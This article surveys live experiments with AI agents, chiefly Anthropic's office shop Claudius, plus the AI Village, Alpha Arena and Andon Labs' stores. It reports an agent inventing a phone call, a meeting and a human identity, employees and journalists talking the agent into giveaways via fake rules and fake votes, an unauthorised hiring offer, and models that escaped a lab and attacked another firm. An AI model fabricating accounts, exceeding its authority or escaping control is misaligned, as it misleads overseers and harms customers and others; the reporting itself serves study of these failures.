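# Real-world experiments with AI agents, from Project Vend to the AI Village

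## What is a live experiment with an AI agent, and which ones were run?

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. From 2025 on, several organisations gave agents real money, email, internet accounts and shops to run, and watched what they did. The best-known cases are Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the AI Village, in which models from competing companies share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals on the live internet. Other organisers gave models money to trade with. By spring 2026, agents were also managing a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both with human staff.

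All of these are live experiments, meaning studies in which the organiser deliberately lets an agent's actions affect real people, money, accounts or premises.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot click a button or change a price. Those actions are carried out by software around the model, which developers call the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, a place to keep notes and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions at the start of the model's input.

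In *How the AI Village works*, the organisers' guide, Binksmith explains that a server first sends the model a prompt that describes its situation and lists its tools. The model replies in a fixed format that names one tool and how to use it, for example to type some text, click at certain coordinates or send a message to the group chat. The server carries out the instruction on a computer connected to the internet, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. The model then picks another action, and the cycle continues for as long as the server runs.

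Project Vend worked the same way, with a shopkeeper's tools. Anthropic gave Claude web search, an email tool, a way to keep notes, access to the workplace chat service Slack and control over the prices at the self-checkout. Suppose an employee asks on Slack for an unusual drink. The scaffold puts that message into the model's prompt. The model outputs a request for a web search, and the scaffold runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. The model may then email a wholesaler, set a price or reply to the employee. The model only produces text that software acts on, but each result feeds into its next choice without a person typing anything in between.

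Scaffolds vary widely in how much they offer a model. Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company Nof1 let six models trade cryptocurrency, used a minimal one. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received market data and the state of its account every two or three minutes. It could bet on rising or falling prices, hold, or close a position. It had no web search, no news and no long record of its earlier reasoning. The account itself carried over from one call to the next, and it listed each open position and the exit plan the model had written for it.

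Any live experiment therefore tests a model and a scaffold together, and either can cause poor results. The Village's organisers tried to find out how much their scaffold mattered by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different one, based on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence, but this is an impression from watching two agents, so it rules out little more than a severe handicap from the scaffold. Binksmith also acknowledges that a scaffold built for one task would probably beat a general one at that task, as happened when developers wrote special software to help models play Pokémon. The Village keeps its scaffold general because a specialised one makes it hard to tell the model's ability from the programmer's.

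Memory also shapes an agent's behaviour over weeks. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The instructions, the latest messages, the recent screenshots and anything else the agent needs for its next action have to fit inside it. An agent that works for an hour may stay within the limit, but one that runs a shop for a month will exceed it. Anthropic supplied the note-keeping tools so that Claude could look up information such as current balances and projected cash flow after the original messages had dropped out of the context window.

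In the Village the procedure is more regular. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep. It adds this note to the end of the agent's existing memory, clears the rest of the context, and starts a new session with the updated memory in the prompt. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it. AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, a profile of an OpenAI model that spent part of April 2025 in the Village, records 109 computer actions and 13 messages an hour. At that pace, 40 actions take about 20 minutes, and an agent would write a dozen notes in the Village's present four-hour working day.

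The agents inherit their own pasts as summaries, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. AI Digest published one rewritten memory from the Village's first project. It begins with a preface stating that the new version keeps the same information with less redundant wording, then names the team of four models and their charity fundraiser. If the preface is wrong, the agent will have trouble noticing, since its next session starts from the summary. Binksmith reports that an agent will sometimes leave its Twitter account out of its notes and never tweet again. A search tool partly fixes this by letting the agent ask a question about a range of dates, which another model answers after reading the chat transcript for that period.

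Organisers can also read the notes that agents write. Andon Labs, which built the Project Vend shop with Anthropic, let its vending-machine agents write private notes and told the agents that nobody else could see them. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), staff and monitoring software read every note.

### What separates a live experiment from a simulation, a product or an accident

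In a simulation, software imitates the customers, suppliers, money or websites. Andon Labs had already built one, Vending-Bench, in which models run an imaginary vending-machine business. The equivalent in finance is paper trading, where a model places pretend orders at real prices.

One study can mix real and simulated parts, so it makes more sense to ask which channels were real than to classify whole projects as real or fake. Project Vend's first phase had real customers, goods and a refrigerator. Claude's email tool, however, could not send real emails, and the organisers did not tell Claude that the "wholesaler" it wrote to was Andon Labs. The shop still counts as a live experiment because people paid money and took goods home. A pricing mistake could cost the shop money that afternoon, but a mistake in an email to a supplier would have reached only Andon Labs.

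The line between a live experiment and an ordinary commercial product is less clear. A customer buys an agent to use it for their own purposes, while the organiser of an experiment runs one to learn how it behaves. Nof1 does both. Its main business, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), is a system that retail traders use to build trading agents for their own strategies, while its Alpha Arena compares models in public. ThinkAdvisor adds that individuals and start-ups set up many such trading contests to help launch other products.

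Andon Labs' shops are harder to classify. They sell real goods to paying customers, and Business Today (2026) describes the Stockholm café as an actual business, not just a demonstration. Andon Labs says it wants to expose safety problems in autonomous organisations before they can cause widespread harm. Its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, also mentions launching and scaling such organisations. The shops belong among the live experiments because of the company's stated research purpose, though it also has a commercial interest in showing that agents can run businesses.

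An accident is not a live experiment, because no organiser chose to run it. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes much of the blame to operational mistakes that had given models online access.

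### Four kinds of exposure

"Real world" covers very different risks, and the experiments did not all run the same ones.

Financial risk is the easiest kind to limit. Nof1 gave each of its six models $10,000, so the amount at risk was known from the start, and any loss would fall mainly on Nof1. The agent in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop had a budget of $100,000 and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Customers can also lose money if an agent takes a payment and fails to deliver.

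An agent can easily message a charity, a supplier or a job applicant who has never heard of the experiment. The message is hard to take back, and the recipient spends time on it even if it is pointless. The Village's organisers eventually began requiring agents to get their approval before contacting strangers. Outsiders can also influence the agents by sending them advice or distractions.

Agents can publish through accounts on public websites. Each Village agent gets a Google account with Gmail and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many other websites accept a Google login, so agents could join them by themselves, and some signed up for Twitter, the newsletter platform Substack and Printful, which prints merchandise to order. The agents can also put websites online. What they publish may stay online long after the project ends.

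An experiment with premises and staff also involves landlords, labour law and people's wages. An agent can't do physical work such as stacking shelves, so someone else must. In Anthropic's office, Andon Labs employees did this as a service. In the San Francisco boutique, the agent hired two people, although Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

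A single experiment can combine all four. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of the boutique's agent, Luna, lists Luna's daily decisions as vendor outreach, pricing, orders, staff schedules, website updates and social media. An agent's description of its own work deserves some caution, but Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) also reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and vendors.

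### The organisers and their experiments

Anthropic develops the Claude models, so in Project Vend it was testing its own product, at first on its own staff. The shop was operating by March 2025, and Anthropic announced it publicly that June. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company added machines in New York and London and let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system in their newsroom.

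Andon Labs is a start-up with offices in San Francisco and Stockholm that tests AI safety by building businesses for agents to run. Project Vend was part of a wider network. By August 2025 the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI firms and related companies, with six models and more than 500 users. It announced the San Francisco boutique, Andon Market, on 9 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the company signed a three-year lease and told its agent, Luna, to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. The Stockholm café followed nine days later under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona arranged suppliers, staff and food permits, while human baristas make the coffee.

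Sage, a US charity, runs the AI Village and publishes AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends to policymakers and the public. The Village opened on 1 April 2025 with four agents and has since grown to more than 15, at a cost of around $10,000 a month. Its organisers usually set a new goal each week. *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by a donor who pledged $100,000, calls the project a "qualitative benchmark", meaning a test that produces observations of behaviour instead of a score. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a separate project, the Agent Village of June 2026, which gave personal agents to people at a month-long gathering.

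The first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena began on the evening of 17 October 2025, New York time, according to time stamps in the firm's published prompts. It ended on 3 November, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. In May 2026 the firm was preparing a second season, with web search and more data for the models.

The models in these projects quickly become outdated. Project Vend used three versions of Claude in 2025, and the AI Village adds leading new models as they come out.

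| Experiment | Organiser | Start | Agent or models | Exposure | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | By March 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4.0 and 4.5 | Money, messages to customers, office premises | Anthropic staff, later Wall Street Journal reporters |
| AI Village | Sage | 1 April 2025 | At first four models from Anthropic and OpenAI; later also Google, DeepSeek and others | Messages, public accounts, donations or sales under some goals | Recipients of emails, users of websites, charities, donors |
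| Alpha Arena, season one | Nof1 | 17 October 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3-Max | Money | Nof1, traders on the other side of each deal |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Labs | Announced 9 April 2026 | Luna | All four kinds | Employees, job applicants, vendors, customers |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Andon Labs | 18 April 2026 | Mona, on Google's Gemini | Money, messages, premises and staff | Baristas, job applicants, suppliers, customers, public authorities |

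## What happened when Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's office?

The shop in the first phase of Project Vend was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's lunchroom, with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in spring 2025 under the nickname Claudius, with instructions to make a profit. The shop instead lost about a fifth of its value, and for part of two days Claudius told people it was human.

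Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality* that they built the first version of the shop in about three days by reusing the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, and replacing the simulated parts. They thought vandals would damage a machine in a public place, so they offered it to Anthropic, which was already a client.

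They expected Claudius to work mainly from sales figures, dropping snacks that sold badly and trying new ones. They had not designed the shop to take orders, but Anthropic's staff sent it requests over Slack, and the shop got an account on the payment app Venmo so that people could pay. According to Backlund, most of what the founders learned came from these requests for odd items.

### The instructions, the tools and the staged parts

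Anthropic published an excerpt from the system prompt in its June 2025 report. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also gave a starting balance, a name, an email address, the machine's location and the address of a "home office" where the main stock was kept. Anthropic warned the model against large orders because each slot in the machine held about ten products and the storeroom held about 30 of each.

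The prompt also stated that Claudius was a digital agent, and that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer its questions for free. Anthropic separately told Claudius that it could sell more than ordinary office snacks.

| Tool or channel | What Claudius could do | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Look for products and sellers | The real web |
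| Email | Request restocking, write to wholesalers | A tool that could not send real email; Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler |
| Notes | Save balances, cash-flow projections and other information for later | Text that the model could look up again |
| Slack | Answer requests and complaints | Real messages from Anthropic employees, although Claudius had instructions saying that it was using email |
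| Checkout | Change prices | The prices that customers saw on the iPad |
| Physical work | Ask for restocking and inspections | Andon Labs employees, who came to the office |

The goods were real, so Andon Labs must have bought them from real sellers. But Claudius never had to bargain with a supplier trying to profit from it, or discover that one was unreliable, so the experiment tested how a model deals with customers much more than how it deals with suppliers.

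By Anthropic's own account, Claude's messages to wholesalers went only to Andon Labs, but several press accounts get this wrong. Landymore, in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known*, writes that Claude could contact outside distributors. In the New Yorker, Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?* says the messages went to Andon Labs "first", as a precaution, which suggests that they then went on to someone else. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* correctly describes the email system as simulated. Another popular story, in which Claude reports a $2 daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime, comes from Vending-Bench, not the office shop.

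### What sold, and at what price

Claudius was good at finding products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. When another employee suggested taking pre-orders for special items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. It also kept track of its stock and reordered when supplies ran low.

Claudius also turned down harmful requests. It received plenty of them, because Anthropic's employees tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. TIME reports that it refused to sell methamphetamine. It also refused to explain how to make harmful substances. Lewis-Kraus reports that when someone asked about broadswords and flails, it replied that medieval weapons were not suitable for a vending machine. This is a decent result against customers who know how language models work, but it is weak evidence of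 how Claudius would have handled someone determined, because most of these customers were joking and Anthropic does not give the number of attempts.

Pricing went much worse. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and soon many colleagues wanted one. Claudius ordered around 40 cubes, TIME reports, and sold most of them at a loss. It had quoted prices without any research, so it lost money on goods that could have made a large profit.

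The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. On one day in April it fell by 17%, which Lewis-Kraus attributes to an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes. If the shop was still worth close to $1,000 that morning, it lost about $170 that day, which was most of the month's loss. The shop never came near bankruptcy, the only failure that Claude's prompt included a warning about.

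Customers also talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes over Slack, and it let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that it often gave in to appeals to fairness, for example when someone complained that a colleague had a code and they did not. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

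In an Anthropic video transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, one employee describes persuading Claudius that they were Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a code that gave their followers 10% off. When somebody mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius rewarded the employee with a free cube. Other employees then tried to convince Claudius that they were influencers too.

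The staff discount was a more basic mistake. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Suppose a drink costs the shop $3 and Claudius adds 20%, for a list price of $3.60. An employee with the discount pays $2.70, and the shop loses 30 cents on every can. To break even, the discounted price has to equal the cost:

0.75 × list price = cost, so list price = cost ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33 × cost

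The list price must therefore be a third above cost, or $4 for the $3 drink, for the shop to break even. The few outsiders who pay full price barely help. If 99% of buyers pay three-quarters of the list price and 1% pay all of it, the break-even markup falls only from 33.3% to 32.9%. A discount can make sense if it brings in customers who would otherwise stay away, but one that nearly everybody gets has the same effect as lowering the list price.

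Claudius replied that the employee had made "an excellent point". After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again.

It also missed chances to charge more. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15. Claudius answered that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. By not taking the order, it gave up $85, minus whatever Andon Labs would have charged for labour, and three sales like that would have covered the month's loss.

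Anthropic found only one case in which Claudius raised a price because of high demand. It raised Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

According to Anthropic's report, Claudius also told customers for a while to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. Lewis-Kraus and Landymore both misreport this as Claudius sending money to an invented account. Claudius probably could not have paid anyone directly, since none of the tools in the report made payments. When Anthropic described the shop's second phase that December, it wrote that it "still" had not given Claudius a payment interface. The mistake could have lost the shop a sale and customers their money, though Anthropic does not report that anyone lost money.

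### 31 March and 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody by that name worked there, and the conversation had not happened. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

The exchange went on overnight. Customers had been complaining about orders that never arrived, according to Lewis-Kraus, and Claudius wrote to Andon Labs' management about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone", adding that it had phoned the company's main office to complain. Backlund replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call, since Andon Labs had no main office. Claudius then said it had visited in person to sign the original contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. It also told Backlund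 that the partnership had been productive but that it was time to find other suppliers.

By the morning of 1 April, Claudius was telling customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In one message, quoted by TIME, it said it was already at the vending machine and would be there until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. According to Andon Labs' account in a video transcribed by Learning Library, when people pointed out that Claudius had not been there, it replied that it had and they had missed it.

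Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its email tool could not send real email, so the messages could not have reached the team.

The episode ended when Claudius learned that it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic writes that the model eventually realised this, while in the video's version somebody had to point it out. Claudius then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic security, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the modification had happened. Claudius gave this explanation to some baffled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

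Anthropic could not say what had set this off or how Claudius had recovered. It acknowledged that the setup was deceptive in some ways and that Claudius had come across one of them, which was that it was communicating over Slack, not email. That may have added to the confusion, but the mismatch was part of the shop's design and does not explain why the trouble started that afternoon.

Claudius's notes may have contributed, since it had little to check them against. If it had recorded Sarah or the contract signing as facts, later prompts could have repeated them and kept the story going. Its note about the invented meeting could then have ended the story by supplying a new explanation. This is a guess, because Anthropic describes that note but does not show what Claudius wrote down the day before.

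Anthropic's *The persona selection model* later used the blazer message as an example of an AI assistant describing itself as human. In a fuller version of the theory, Anthropic suggests thinking of a language model as an actor or author who can simulate a huge range of characters, including the AI assistant. Weeks of messages about contracts, suppliers and late deliveries look a lot like a human shopkeeper's correspondence. On this theory, the model might slip into playing that shopkeeper, even with a system prompt that calls it a digital agent. The theory makes the episode easier to understand, but it would not have let anyone predict it.

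The episode happened once, in one shop, so it shows that a model can behave this way but not how often to expect it. Anthropic drew no conclusion about how common such episodes would become, but it was concerned about their effects outside an experiment. An agent like this could distress its customers and co-workers, and if many businesses used agents built on similar models, those agents might all go wrong for the same reason.

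### Does the evidence support Anthropic's diagnosis?

Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" to run an office vending business. It also thought it could fix the causes of most of the failures, and pointed to the model's training, tools and memory.

Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests. The discounts fit this explanation well, especially those people got by complaining about fairness. Petersson gives a similar account in Latent Space. Andon Labs had wanted Claudius to act like an entrepreneur, who might stock an unusual product once five other people had asked for it, but Claudius did whatever anyone asked. Petersson says this has changed in more recent models, which have had more reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results.

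Helpfulness does not explain everything, though. A model that was just eager to please should have accepted the Irn-Bru order, because the customer wanted the drink and was offering to overpay for it. Claudius put the customer off and lost the profit, which looks more like poor commercial judgement or a failure to follow up. Helpfulness also does not explain the invented Venmo account, which helped nobody.

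Anthropic admits that its employees are not typical customers, and many of them enjoyed seeing what they could get out of the machine. Claudius might have given away less to ordinary office workers, but it is impossible to tell how much less because the experiment had no other group of customers for comparison.

The evidence that weak tools contributed to the shop's problems is fairly strong. Andon Labs had adapted the software from a simulation in a few days, for a shop that was not supposed to take special orders. A single agent had to switch between many Slack conversations, each about a different product, without a customer database. Claudius was later given a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, which suggests that in the first phase it could not always see those costs and so could easily sell at a loss.

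Even so, Claudius often quoted a price for metal cubes without using the web search it had, and better search would not have fixed that. Anthropic later found that one of its most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. This suggests that part of the problem was the lack of a fixed procedure.

Memory is the hardest of the three to judge. Anthropic calls learning and memory "substantial challenges", and its clearest example is the return of the discount codes. But the codes could have returned for at least two reasons. Claudius may have lost track of its decision to abolish them, or it may have had the decision in its notes and given in to the next person who asked. A better memory would fix only the first problem. Anthropic has not published what was in the prompt when Claudius issued the next code, which we would need to see to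 tell which happened.

Anthropic's most ambitious claim was that the experiment "suggests that AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon". It conceded that this might seem odd given the results. But it argued that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures, that models were improving quickly, and that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

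The last point is sensible, but the first phase provides almost no evidence on it. No person ran the same refrigerator for a month, so it is unclear how much a human manager would have made from these customers. Anthropic did not publish what it cost to run the model, or how many hours Andon Labs' staff spent supporting it. Claudius told people what to order and stock, which is the part of a manager's job that Anthropic had in mind. It did not hire or train them, and during a dispute with the people who restocked the shop, it made up a phone call and a visit.

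The remaining claim is a forecast that the faults could be fixed, and later events have supported it. The shop went on to make a modest profit with newer models and better tools. In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that agents were hiring staff and managing supply chains without a human decision-maker. Petersson's company builds those businesses, so this is not a neutral assessment. But agents were by then managing people in real shops, which nobody could have predicted from the refrigerator's sales figures in April 2025.

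## Did newer models, better tools and an AI manager fix the shop?

The changes mostly fixed the shop's ordinary sales. Over the rest of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better software and two AI colleagues, and the shop largely stopped having weeks when it lost money. But people could still trick Claudius. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal that autumn, reporters got it to give away nearly all its stock.

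In the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic rewrote the instructions but did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", got a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Anthropic joked that the international expansion might be early, since the shop could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

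### New tools and a checklist

Most of the new tools addressed something that had gone wrong in the spring.

| Change | How it worked | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | One system for customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Lost or confused orders |
| Visible purchase costs | The stock list always showed what the shop had paid | Selling below cost by accident |
| Web browser | Claudius could open sellers' pages and compare suppliers | Prices based on guesswork |
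| Payment links | Customers could pay before Claudius ordered | Special orders that nobody paid for |
| Reminders and feedback forms | Claudius could schedule tasks for itself and survey customers | Forgotten follow-ups |
| Required checks | Claudius had to research price and delivery time before answering a request | Low quotes and impossible delivery dates |

Showing the agent its costs could only prevent accidental losses. An agent that knows it paid $3 for a drink can still sell it for $2 because a customer tells it a sad story. Payment links protect the shop when someone asks for a $50 novelty and loses interest before it arrives, because the customer has already paid.

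The browser let Claudius look at products but not pay for them. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would have to go through a person to buy anything.

The required checks were one of the most effective changes. They made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", since a checklist can substitute for the experience a new employee lacks.

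Andon Labs also divided the Slack conversations, which a single agent had been handling, among several branches of that agent. Backlund explains in Latent Space that the branches worked in parallel so that each could concentrate on its own thread. They shared some memory, and customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper.

### Seymour Cash and Clothius

The most noticeable change was that Claudius got a boss. Andon Labs added a second agent as chief executive, named it Seymour Cash, and prompted it to put profit first in order to curb Claudius's habit of saying yes to customers.

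Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, the new manager praised Claudius for $408.75 in revenue, announced a quarterly target of $15,000 and ended with "Build the empire." Seymour Cash also required approval for every financial decision and banned margins below 50%. Taken literally, that rule meant a drink that cost the shop $3 had to sell for at least $6. The message also contained a mistake, because the figures it gave for revenue so far ($2,649.20) and the remaining gap ($12,287.25) added up to about $64 less than the target.

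After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer, but approved about eight times as many.

These figures do not show whether the shop gained money overall. Suppose every item sold for $10 and the shop had typically granted ten 25% discounts and one full refund a week. Cutting the discounts to two would save $20, but two extra refunds would cancel that saving. Anthropic has not published the amounts involved. Some refunds may have gone to people whose orders never arrived, and a well-run shop would have paid those too. Still, Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

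A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If Claudius and its manager each fall for one bad request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad request in a hundred will get past both. But if they fall for the same requests, one in ten will still get through, the same as with no manager.

Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Their different prompts seem to have helped for a while. Backlund says Seymour Cash would start out tough on margins. Claudius would then explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour Cash would agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would hold the same view.

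Staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had been chatting all night and had drifted into the subject of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", though the shop's machines were on two continents at most. Claudius answered with its own list of ultimate achievements. When Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by similarity, one group consisted of religious and existential material.

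Anthropic had seen something similar when it tested the Claude 4 models, and called it a "spiritual bliss attractor state". Petersson hypothesizes that during a long conversation, the two agents' context windows fill up with each other's words and little outside information, and the agents revert to the helpful-assistant behavior they learned in training. This could explain both the leniency and the mysticism, though nobody has tested it on the shop. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped the overnight talks.

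Clothius, the other new agent, was more successful. It designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, using tools that let it place images on products and order them. Many of its items made a decent profit, and its most popular custom product was an Anthropic stress ball. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave the logos itself. One exception was a line of "Vendings and Stuff"-branded hats, which sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not work out.

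Anthropic thinks Clothius did well partly because its job was separate from Claudius's. Clothius took over the merchandise, and Claudius sold food and drinks. Seymour Cash mostly gave a second opinion on Claudius's decisions, and it ran on the same model as Claudius.

### What caused the improvement?

Anthropic's results cannot show how much each change contributed, because the changes overlapped. The company kept adjusting the system throughout the year and says the two phases were not clearly separated.

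The number of discounts fell by 80% after Seymour Cash became Claudius's manager, but Anthropic also gives some of the credit to better prompts for Claudius and mentions that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. Newer models were being introduced as well. Any of these changes could have reduced discounts without a manager.

The profit figures have the same problem because Anthropic combined them across all locations, so they reflect new customers in New York and London as well as changes in the agents. With four machines, Anthropic could have left Seymour Cash out of one office for a month and compared the results. But Anthropic and Andon Labs were trying to get a shop to work, and they made improvements wherever they saw a chance to.

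The evidence is stronger for the required checks than for the other changes. After the checks were introduced, Claudius quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, as you would expect if it had begun to look them up. There is no comparable evidence for the customer records or the reminders, which probably helped, though how much is unknown.

### Onions, shoplifters and a disputed election

Claudius and its manager remained easy to talk into things. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price set in advance. Seymour Cash called the idea "brilliant" and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The price was the midpoint of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80.

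Under these terms the shop would not supply any onions. The engineer would buy them elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference in cash:

payment from shop to engineer = 400 × (January price − $0.65)

If onions cost $0.80 a pound in January, the engineer would pay $320 for them and the shop would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60. At $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The engineer could never owe more than $260, even if onions became free, but there was no limit on what the shop could owe. At $2 a pound, it would owe $540. The proposed terms did not include a fee to the shop for taking this risk.

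Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958. A futures contract fixes a price today for goods to be delivered later. Congress banned onion futures after two traders bought up most of the onions in Chicago in 1955, bet that the price would fall, and flooded the market. The price collapse ruined many growers, who blamed speculation. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

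Anthropic writes that the act bans contracts of this kind, but the act's wording is narrower. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024), covers onion contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which means an organised exchange. A private deal in an office would probably fall outside it, although other US rules on derivatives might still apply. The agents missed the legal question when they agreed to the deal, and they dropped the deal as soon as somebody objected. Anthropic does not mention them checking the objection.

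Claudius also responded badly to a report of shoplifting. An employee told it that several people had taken things from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it didn't know who they were. It then tried to recruit the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage of $16.50. Another employee pointed out that the pay was too low and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius replied that the job would need the chief executive's approval anyway.

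Andon Labs had asked Claudius to hold a vote on a name for the new AI chief executive, and the vote went wrong. According to Petersson, one participant claimed that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had pledged the votes of all Apple's employees, and Claudius added 164,000 votes to that person's suggestion. Anthropic reports a similar trick involving "Big Dawg", a name suggested by an employee called Mihir. A colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence.

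Claudius then lost track of what the vote was for and announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control and install Seymour Cash. Petersson says the human chief executive resigned the next day.

These incidents did little damage because they took place among colleagues who were having fun and sometimes stepped in to correct the agents. But they all showed that Claudius had no reliable way to check a claim about what had happened or who was in charge, and that it tended to believe whoever was speaking.

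### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By the autumn, Anthropic's employees had largely lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company looked for new people to try. Joanna Stern, the Journal's technology columnist, agreed in mid-November to host a machine. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the three weeks that followed. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the article.

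The machine was a cabinet with a large refrigerator attached and a touch screen for payments. It had no sensors or locks, so Claudius could not tell what people were taking. Stern stocked the shelves, logged the contents and bolted a makeshift security camera on top, but otherwise the shop relied on its customers' honesty.

The newsroom first tried the older setup, with Sonnet 3.7 and no manager. Claudius followed its rules strictly while only a few people were in the Slack channel. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. After one of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to adopt a fictional communist past, it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. When another cited a nonexistent company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, it cut every price to zero.

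Claudius also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. It told one journalist that it had left cash beside the machine, and she went to look for it. By then the business had lost more than $1,000. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which probably explains why the headline on Stern's article put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

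Claudius may not have been able to complete these purchases alone. Anthropic did not give Claudius a way to make payments in either phase. If the same was true in the newsroom, a person must have paid for the PlayStation, and that human check on spending did not stop a purchase that a shop owner would have refused.

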